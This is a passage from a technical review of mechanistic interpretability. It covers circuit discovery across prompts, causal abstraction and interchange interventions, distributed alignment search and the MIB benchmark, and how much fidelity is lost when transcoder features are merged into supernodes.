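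Next, they looked for a circuit that covers all the sums. They examined the virtual weights among only those features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. This restriction removed most of the interference without any correction for co-activation, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for particular numbers feed lookup table features, which feed features for sums. For example, the feature for answers ending in 5 gets input from the features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs whose sums end in 5. The graph for 36 + 59 was one instance of this more general circuit. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

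Addition is easy to check exhaustively, and its prompts all share one form, so the positions line up. For most other behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues found the global connections hard to understand. One exception was a group of features for harmful requests, which get input from features for specific kinds of harm. The other connections are hard to understand partly because of interference and partly because virtual weights leave out everything that passes through attention heads. Including it would require knowing when each head attends where.

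### One task with several circuits

All the rules for combining graphs assume that the prompts share a mechanism. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using IOI, where Wang and colleagues had found one circuit with seven classes of heads. Their method, ACC++, traces why each head attends to a particular token. It splits the matrix that compares queries with keys into separate directions and treats what each earlier component writes along each direction as a possible signal. It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ needs only one run of the model per prompt, with no transcoder or altered prompts. The IOI circuits it found in GPT-2 small had an average of 85 nodes and 154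 edges.

Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The correct name comes first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared and clustered the circuits by that overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording. In 2024, Ge and colleagues had already noticed subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small.

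Name mover head 9.9 copies the correct name in both clusters, but the signals that direct its attention point in partly opposite directions. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' pipeline labels "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to the matching token, "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this signal is not available, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

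Averaging over the two clusters would therefore partly cancel the inputs to head 9.9 and describe neither cluster. Franco and colleagues instead represent each cluster by the single-prompt circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that cluster. This circuit can't mix mechanisms, though it may include quirks of its own prompt.

mGPT, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same heads, and their circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance between languages was 0.88, but this comes from only six language pairs.

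There is stronger evidence for the clusters than for the explanation of them. A language model wrote the signal labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their label fits better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another.

### Many circuits that do the same job

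Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used that transfer test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and got a very different result. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control condition with words from all bands. They drew three separate samples for each condition, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

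They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing each edge (a connection between components) in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes. The circuits looked different across bands. The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, and the accuracy when only the circuit's edges carry their normal values.

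| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Two circuits from different bands overlap only slightly less than two circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, three extractions from one band shared only 21–27% of their edges, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data used to extract the others. Most of the difference between circuits therefore comes from the extraction. When a model has several routes to the same result, ACDC can remove any one of them, and which one stays depends on small differences in the data.

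The averages hide a difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits from rarer words had more edges. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits from rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

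The experiment also tested the rules for combining circuits. The intersection, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, kept 71% of a circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. It fails in larger models because the circuits use different routes, as in the toy graphs. In the four models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the intersection and the full circuit. On subject-verb agreement, these edges matched the accuracy of full circuits in all five models.

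Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured transfer more specifically by adding one band's extra edges to the intersection. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself. They describe the extra edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains equal the whole gap between the intersection and the full circuit, and elsewhere they report that such edges add almost nothing. The numbers make more sense if the added edges include everything outside the intersection. In that case, some of the transfer comes from edges that other bands' circuits also contain, and the plain accuracies in the table are the better evidence.

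In a separate test that didn't depend on the extracted circuits, the researchers patched the model's state at the last token of one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

To check whether these tests could detect two different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and ablating the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers. The usual procedure then separated the rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of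 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the extra edges for one rule didn't help with the other. This control shows that the method can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but not that it would detect a small one in a pretrained model.

The result also depends on how researchers evaluate the circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections. For the connections found in all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. An intersection that is missing most of the necessary connections can therefore look almost complete, because source-level evaluation restores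 them.

### Different signals and different edges

Franco and colleagues found different mechanisms behind one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same mechanism behind different circuits. These findings can both be right, because Franco and colleagues reversed the names, which changes the cues that identify the correct one, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues used rarer words, which doesn't change how to copy a word.

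They also compared circuits at different levels of detail. ACC++ distinguishes the signals that pass through a connection, while ACDC only keeps or removes the connection. A circuit transferred between the two name orders would keep its connections into head 9.9, and these could carry whichever signal the new prompt requires. The transfer might then succeed even though the head uses different cues. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

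Conversely, some of Franco and colleagues' clusters might not be separate mechanisms. The many small clusters in Pythia-160M follow only the wording, and some could be interchangeable routes to the same result. The opposing signals into head 9.9, however, are good evidence of a real difference between the name orders.

This suggests clustering the graphs of single prompts first, then testing whether one cluster's circuits and signals work in another, and taking a majority vote only among those that do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition for such a vote, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. They leave open whether circuits made of transcoder features behave the same way. The "during" prompts suggest that voting would be harder with transcoder features, because a narrow feature may never reach a majority unless someone first groups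 it with others that do the same job.

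## When is a high-level algorithm a correct summary of a network?

With the methods described so far, researchers merge the parts of a circuit into groups and then ask what each group does. Researchers who use causal abstraction instead first write down an algorithm that the network might be running, then test whether states of the network behave like the algorithm's variables. The criterion for this test comes from the general theory of causation, where people have long merged many small variables into a few large ones, sometimes incorrectly.

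*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses cholesterol to illustrate a bad merger of variables. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that raised it gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the risk, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease. Changing a supernode's value likewise has no single effect on the output if its members push the output in opposite directions.

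### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable's causes no longer affect it, and the model recomputes everything downstream using the constant. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms come from its weights. An algorithm with three or four steps is also a causal model.

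Call the network L and the algorithm H. Comparing them requires a map τ, which turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and a map ω, which turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, H is an exact transformation of L if every intervention i that ω covers satisfies

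τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

In words, intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern argued that this requirement is too weak. Rubenstein and colleagues had stated it for probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between two models. A researcher can also choose ω separately from τ and pair interventions in a way that hides a mismatch. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ.

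They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition. It divides the low-level variables into separate cells, one for each high-level variable, and computes each high-level value using only the variables in its cell. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the definition with an extra cell for low-level variables that the algorithm leaves out.

A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation, "same" or "different". The proposed algorithm has a variable B1 for whether x1 equals x2, a variable B2 for whether x3 equals x4, and an output for whether B1 equals B2. Two neurons in the network's first hidden layer compute

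h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1).

If the inputs are equal, both neurons are 0; otherwise exactly one is 1. The cell for B1 therefore contains both neurons, and its value is "same" if h1 = h2. Neither neuron is enough on its own, since h1 is 0 both when the inputs match and when x2 is larger. The four neurons of the next layer don't correspond to anything in the algorithm, so they go into the leftover cell.

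Whether a summary is correct also depends on which interventions it has to cover. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. A high-level model might keep only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. That works if the only interventions are to run or drop an advertisement. But forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the high-level model, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. Similarly, an algorithm can correctly predict the effect of replacing a whole group of neurons without predicting the effect of changing one of them.

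### Swapping a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x1 + x2, encodes S in a particular group of neurons, and then adds x3. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then reruns the base input with that group's activations replaced by those from the source run. Causal abstraction researchers call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, S changes from 3 to 9 while x3 stays 3, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

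If the network answers 12, the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but other hypotheses also predict 12. The table shows what the network would output for this source input and one other if the group encoded something else.

| What the group encodes | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x1 | 9 | 9 |
| x1 + x2 | 12 | 14 |
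| x2 + x3 | 12 | 13 |
| x1 + x3 | 12 | 11 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 15 | 16 |

Each number in the first source is 3 higher than in the base, so every sum of two numbers gives the same answer. With the second source, the answers differ. Because some swaps can't distinguish between the sums, researchers run many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

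An interchange intervention only puts the network in states that it reaches on real inputs. Steering can set a feature to −4 times its value, which may put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach, so it is less clear what the result shows about normal operation.

IIA depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the algorithm predicts a changed output for only half of them, swapping neurons that have no effect on the output still scores 50%. A useful set includes many pairs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

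Even a perfect IIA score does not show that an algorithm meets the formal definition, which covers every intervention on every combination of variables. Researchers usually compute IIA by swapping one variable at a time on a sample of inputs, and it compares only the final outputs. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction in which each step of the algorithm must match its own part of the low-level model. They also note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which purpose. Networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxes the requirement of an exact match. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, define the error as the largest gap between the result of intervening and then summarising and the result of summarising and then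 intervening.

When a simple algorithm matches a network imperfectly, no score can settle whether it is still the better summary. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two things are the same, except for one combination of inputs. Strictly, it implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simple algorithm may still explain more. It lets a researcher say that the network answered wrongly because it mistook two different things for the same, whereas under the complicated algorithm there was no mistake.

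### Distributed alignment search

The adding example assumed that S has neurons of its own. Trained networks usually spread several variables over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a network trained to compare pairs, as in the example above. The researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to any sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer's activation space.

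To see what a rotation does, suppose two neurons in the adding network have the activations

n1 = S + x3 and n2 = S − x3,

and the output layer simply copies n1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the neurons are at (6, 0), and on the source input (4, 5, 6), they are at (15, 3). Swapping n1 gives the output 15, and swapping n2 leaves it at 6. No swap of whole neurons gives 12, although the network clearly represents S.

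S does have its own direction, however. Moving both neurons up by the same amount changes S and leaves x3 alone. The difference between the two runs is (9, 3), and the part of it that lies along this direction is (6, 6). Adding that part to the base state gives (12, 6), and the output is 12. In general, the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where h is the vector of activations and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace.

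Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by training. It starts with random orthogonal directions and adjusts them so that swapping activations along them produces the output the algorithm predicts on as many training pairs as possible. The network's weights do not change. The researcher has to supply the algorithm, the layer, the token position and the number of directions.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied DAS to Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colours to choose from. The high-level algorithm computes the position of the correct choice, from 1 to 4, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and second in the source question, with the letter K. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make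 the model answer B, the base question's second letter. Replacing the letter instead should make it answer K.

For the position variable, DAS had an IIA of 91% in the best layer and 77% averaged over all layers. Replacing the whole activation vector gave 68% and 46%. The gap shows that the model's state contains both variables and that a subspace can separate them. For the letter variable, replacing the whole vector gave 100% in the best layer, because the state at the last token is mostly the answer near the end of the computation. We learn little about the algorithm from a high IIA for a variable so close to the output.

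Rotation is also limited because it cannot give every concept in a layer its own separate directions, although DAS can isolate a few variables for one task. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, consider three concepts that share a two-dimensional space. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so changing one concept also changes at least one of the others. Superposition makes such sharing likely.

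### Which ways of locating a variable work best?

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a track for comparing methods of finding a given variable. Besides DAS and the whole activation vector, Mueller and colleagues tested three ways of dividing up the vector: its individual coordinates, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. They call the coordinates neurons, although most are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each of the three, they trained a mask to pick the coordinates, components or features that best match the variable.

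The table gives the IIA, in per cent, for three variables in Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer.

| Method | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Individual coordinates | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
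| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average for every combination of task and model except addition in Gemma-2 2B. It has an advantage because it is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to build its directions. The others can only select from ready-made units.

More surprisingly, sparse features did not score higher on average than individual coordinates for any variable on which Mueller and colleagues tested both. Features have more readable labels, but when someone specifies a variable in advance, the model evidently does not always store it in readable units. The benchmark did not test the transcoder features that make up attribution graphs, so the result does not directly apply to supernodes.

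The country scores measure whether a swap can change a city's country without changing its continent or language. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. A swap that does nothing should therefore get about half of them right. So should a swap that replaces everything, since it gives the right answer only when the prompt asks about the swapped attribute. The best score for the country, 64%, is not far above this 50% baseline.

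Addition was the clearest failure. The proposed algorithm is the one children learn, with a variable for whether to carry a 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma's results were at chance level, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of the variable in Llama. They suggest that these models may not have such a variable. That would fit what Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines the exact last digit with an estimate of the size of the sum and so doesn't need to carry. But the variable might also exist in a form that these methods cannot find. Telling these two explanations apart would require a network trained to follow a known algorithm.

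The benchmark also includes the IOI task. Wang and colleagues had found that the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on two signals, the position of the repeated name and its identity, but had not located each signal separately. Mueller and colleagues tried every way of assigning the signals to whole heads. The best assignment put the position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the identity in head 8.10. DAS, which can use parts of heads, predicted the logit difference more accurately, with a mean squared error of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. The S-inhibition class was thus a reasonable group of heads, but it contained two high-level variables.

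All of these scores exclude the examples the model got wrong, so they don't measure what happens when it makes a mistake.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how outside teams did on the benchmark. One team entered the causal variable track with two extensions of DAS that add a nonlinear function during training. The simpler one raised the best score in Llama from 64% to 79% for the country variable, from 83% to 89% for the continent and from 70% to 79% for the language. The other, which adds a small neural network, did about equally well on these three and raised the score for the position of the answer from 91% to 94%. For the carried digit, the simpler extension scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS.

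These gains are large for such small changes to the method, at least on city attributes. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the model does not contain, and they ask for further checks. It is also unclear how often nonlinear maps are needed for language models. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence nonlinearly, with a vector's direction encoding a symbol and its length encoding the symbol's place in the sequence. In 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that required a nonlinear map.

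### Finding the algorithm instead of proposing it

Every method above tests an algorithm that someone has proposed. People can propose algorithms for addition because they know how to add, but nobody knows what to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold. The failure with the carried digit suggests that people can guess wrong even on familiar tasks. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level one in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. Several earlier methods also learn abstractions, but many of them need data from both levels.

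Their method relies on the assumption that many low-level variables have the same causes and the same effects. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 each influence neurons 4, 5 and 6, which makes nine connections. If the influence runs entirely through one quantity, a diagram can show that quantity as a factor Z, with three arrows in and three arrows out. With 100 neurons on each side, 10,000 connections become 200. In matrix form,

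A(i,j) = 1 if some factor k has Q(i,k) = 1 and R(j,k) = 1,

where A lists which variables influence which, Q lists which variables feed each factor, and R lists which variables each factor feeds. The assumption is that A has low rank, meaning that the number of factors is much smaller than the number of variables.

Saulus and colleagues prove that if the low-level system has this structure, and each factor's value follows from its inputs without added noise, then the model over the factors is a valid abstraction. The model satisfies the equation for exact transformations whatever the distribution of inputs, so the objection that a convenient distribution can hide a mismatch doesn't apply. The result shows how interventions on neurons change the way the factors are computed, but not how to set a factor to a chosen value by changing neurons.

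The second result is that the matrix A allows only one way to draw the factors, apart from their order. Saulus and colleagues assume here that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that is fed only by that factor. Without this assumption, one could split a factor in two without changing any prediction, much as in feature splitting. Variables that are not anchors can belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction does not allow.

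The third result is that if each factor is a linear function of its inputs, the data determine the factor's values up to scale and a constant shift, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The fourth guarantees that, for sufficiently smooth mechanisms, a better score on the training objective puts a tighter limit on the error of the learned abstraction.

In simulations with known factors and at least some linear mechanisms, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Even wrong mixtures of the true factors correlate with them, so random mixtures are a useful baseline. In one setting with 64 variables and six factors, the method reached 0.93, compared with 0.69 for random mixtures. In a harder setting with 16 variables and three factors, the method reached 0.73, only slightly better than the baseline of 0.68.

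The only test on trained networks used five small ones, each with 96 hidden neurons, trained to detect whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. The obvious algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3. Saulus and colleagues fitted three factors to the networks' activations on new numbers. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relations, the factors scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, while unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

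The networks therefore seem to check whether a number is even, but the evidence for a separate check for 3 is weak. The method may have missed it, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only up to a million. Intervening on the factors could help decide between these explanations, but Saulus and colleagues leave that for future work. The theory also requires knowing the number of factors in advance, and the experiment used only 96 neurons. This is far from discovering the algorithm of a language model, where a single layer has thousands of neurons.

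### Supernodes and high-level variables

A supernode and a high-level variable can look identical in a diagram, but a supernode is only a group of nodes claimed to do similar work on one prompt. A high-level variable has a list of possible values, a rule for reading its current value off the network's state, and a function that computes it from earlier variables. We can therefore use it to predict the exact output after swapping its value, whereas a supernode diagram only lets us predict which groups and outputs should go up or down.

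In the Dallas example, the variable is "the state that contains the city", and the "Texas" supernode corresponds to one of its 50 values. Lindsey and colleagues tested two of these values by replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo's swaps cover every ordered pair of states, so their hit rate is the closest thing to an IIA for supernodes, though not a true IIA because they amplified the target's features instead of inserting the values from another run.

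Englberger and Dhami worked out which changes to a causal graph leave a smaller graph whose interventions still correspond to interventions on the original. Merging two nodes is allowed if the result has no loops. The "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" supernodes reinforce each other through the layers, which creates a loop, so they do not form a valid high-level graph, although each group makes sense on its own. Deleting a node is allowed only if it feeds at most one other node. If a deleted feature raised both "Texas" and "say a capital", the remaining graph would show no cause for the two rising together. Pruning ranks nodes by influence and does not check whether a deleted node fed more than one other.

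Englberger and Dhami also separate two reasons for treating low-level states as the same. The usual definition merges states that have the same effect on later variables, and they add a version that merges states that respond in the same way to earlier variables. ADAG compares neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, so it in effect uses both kinds of similarity, but between neurons rather than states.

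To treat a supernode as a variable, we need a rule for calculating its value. Ameisen and colleagues use one when they report a group's total activation. Beckers and Halpern warn against using such a sum unless different settings with the same total lead to the same outcome. For example, a "Texas" group might have two features. If activations of 4 and 0 make the model say "Austin", but activations of 0 and 4 make it say "Houston", the same total leads to different outputs. The total is then not a valid variable, even if both features deserve the "Texas" label.

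## How much fidelity is lost when components are merged?

A supernode diagram involves four simplifications. A transcoder replaces the MLPs, pruning removes most of the nodes, a person or an algorithm merges many of the rest, and a short label summarizes each group. If the diagram then predicts something the model doesn't do, the error could come from any of these steps. Researchers have measured the losses from transcoders and pruning fairly well and the loss from labels partly, but they have hardly measured the loss from merging.

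### Losses before merging

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for their largest CLT for an 18-layer model. Correction terms make up for this error in a graph for a single prompt, but they are constants, so they stay the same when someone steers a feature, even though the real MLPs respond to the change.

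Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the 18-layer model and inside its rebuilt version, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, even if the rebuilt version's response were rescaled to fit as well as possible, the squared error would still be 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the original model's response. This is close to the measured 0.4, so most of the error at this layer is probably in the direction of the response rather than its size.

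Over further layers, the direction gets gradually worse and the size becomes badly inaccurate, especially for larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation factors are the cause, because the real model recomputes them at every layer and the rebuilt one does not. An arrow that spans a few layers therefore deserves more trust than a long chain of arrows. The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation measures only whether the graph puts the effects in the right order.

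The method also fails on some prompts, which the average doesn't show. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace the source of Claude's refusal.

A CLT also merges some components before anyone groups features into supernodes. In the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, but the CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the features do reinforce each other in the real model, the CLT has simplified the graph by misrepresenting the mechanism.

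The loss from pruning is easier to isolate than the loss from merging, because we can compare the completeness and replacement scores before and after pruning. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. Merging changes neither score, so measuring its loss requires a different metric.

### When merging is exact

Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping by hand "likely loses information", but they chose not to measure how much their simplified diagrams explain. For the prompt that produced the graph, merging keeps the arithmetic exact, because the group's effect on a later node is the sum of its members' effects. But merging can cause errors when someone uses the group's total activation to predict what happens on another prompt or under an intervention.

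Suppose a group has two features, with weights of +1 and −1 onto the same later node. On one prompt their activations are 2 and 1, so the total activation is 3 and the effect on the node is 2 − 1 = +1. On another prompt the activations are 1 and 2, so the total is still 3, but the effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The total is therefore not enough to predict even the sign of the effect.

In general, let the members have activations a(i) and weights w(i) onto the later node, let G be the total activation, and let w̄ be the average weight. The effect is

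Σ w(i) a(i) = w̄ G + Σ (w(i) − w̄) a(i).

The total determines the first term. Merging can lose the second, which is zero if all the weights are equal. The other case where merging loses nothing is when the activations always keep the same ratio, because the effect is then a fixed multiple of G whatever the weights are. If the activations in the example are always in the ratio 2 to 1, the group's effect is always G/3.

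If the group's value were instead the first activation minus the second, it would predict this node perfectly. But predicting a second node, to which both features have a weight of +1, requires the sum. One number can predict every later node only if the members' weights are in the same proportion for each node. This condition is hard to meet for a group of thirteen features, which is why near-duplicates are the safest features to merge.

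Supernodes are usually validated by steering, which multiplies all their activations by the same factor and so keeps the ratio between them fixed. This test can miss members with opposing effects. For example, if two such members have activations of 2 and 1 and a combined direct effect of +1, multiplying both activations by −1 changes the effect to −1, just as it would for a single feature. The group passes the test but can still fail on another prompt where the ratio is different.

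### Four ways to test a group

The condition for exact merging suggests some tests that can fail when joint steering succeeds. The table applies them to the two-feature group.

| Test | Result for a safe merger | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the members' weights onto the same node | Nearly equal | +1 and −1 |
| Divide the size of the net effect by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects | Close to 1 | 1/3 |
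| Insert the members' values from another prompt with the same total | No change | The effect goes from +1 to −1 |
| Fit the effect to the total on some prompts, then predict others | Small error | Predicts +1, but the effect is −1 |

The last row assumes that the fitting prompts had activations of 2 and 1 or 4 and 2, which suggest an effect of G/3, and that the new prompt has activations of 1 and 2.

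Comparing weights and checking for cancellation take little compute because both need only the graph, but neither is conclusive. Members with unequal weights are still safe to merge if their ratio never changes on the prompts of interest, and members with weights of 1 and 10 make the total misleading even though they never cancel. A low ratio in the cancellation test is still a good warning. Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to keep features with opposite effects apart partly because mixing them dilutes the effect of steering.

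The swap and the prediction test come closer to measuring the fidelity lost in merging. A swap is an interchange intervention that leaves the high-level value unchanged, so if the merged diagram is right, the swap should have no effect. It is informative only if the group's total is the same on both prompts but divided differently among its members, and such pairs of prompts may be hard to find for a group of narrow features. The prediction test doesn't need matching pairs. A researcher can also repeat it with a separate weight for each member, and the difference between the two errors is the loss from merging alone.

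An error in the estimate of a target feature's input doesn't affect its activation if the true and estimated inputs are both well below its threshold, but even a tiny error can switch the feature on if the input is right at the threshold. The prediction test should therefore compare the target's activation as well as its input.

### What the label leaves out

Even when features are grouped perfectly, the group's label can be poor. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between their interpretations of features and what the features actually represent another major source of error. They think the interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for when a feature fires and how strongly.

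Patel and colleagues have the most useful data on labels for groups of different sizes. They gave their pipeline more and more features from the same 15 graphs and repeated both detection tests.

| Most influential features given | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| 150 | 9.4 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 200 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
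| All | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |

The scores did not fall when the groups became more than six times as large. The pipeline's last step merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. This reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and raised the scores slightly, with text detection going from 82.1% to 83.2%.

Both tests could miss fidelity lost in merging. Their wrong options come from features that belong to no group. As the pipeline groups more features, those left over are probably less relevant to the prompt and easier to tell apart from the group. The tests also don't check whether a label distinguishes its group from a neighbouring one. If someone merged "Texas" with "say a capital" and relabelled the result, a judge might still pick out the members easily.

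Birardi and Paulo mention a more basic problem. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automatic feature labels can score similarly for a trained transformer and for one with random weights. A label can therefore describe when a unit is active even if the unit isn't part of any learned mechanism. ADAG's label score is more informative about the fidelity lost in merging, because it tests how well a label predicts the group's causes and effects.

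### Worst-case and average error

Causal abstraction can measure all these losses together. An abstraction is exact if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* defines the error as the largest distance between the two results across all permitted interventions and contexts.

In the two-feature example, a high-level model has to assign one effect to a total of 3. If it assigns 0, it is off by 1 on both prompts. Any other value gives a larger error on at least one of them, so the smallest possible worst-case error is 1.

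The worst case is often too strict. A room could average 70°F with one corner heated and the rest freezing, but people don't set thermostats that way, and a fan spreads the heat. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore also defines an error that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be used to carry out the high-level one. If 90% of prompts with a total of 3 have activations of 2 and 1, a model that always predicts +1 has an average error of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, although its worst error is 2. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of approximate matching that leaves open the choice of interventions, distance and average. IIA is a special case of this definition.

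All these numbers depend on the mix of prompts used to measure them. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that earlier work typically fixes the environment and averages or maximises only over interventions, and it defines an error that also covers a range of environments. For a language model, that would mean, for example, taking a group of components found using questions about capitals and testing it on other kinds of text.

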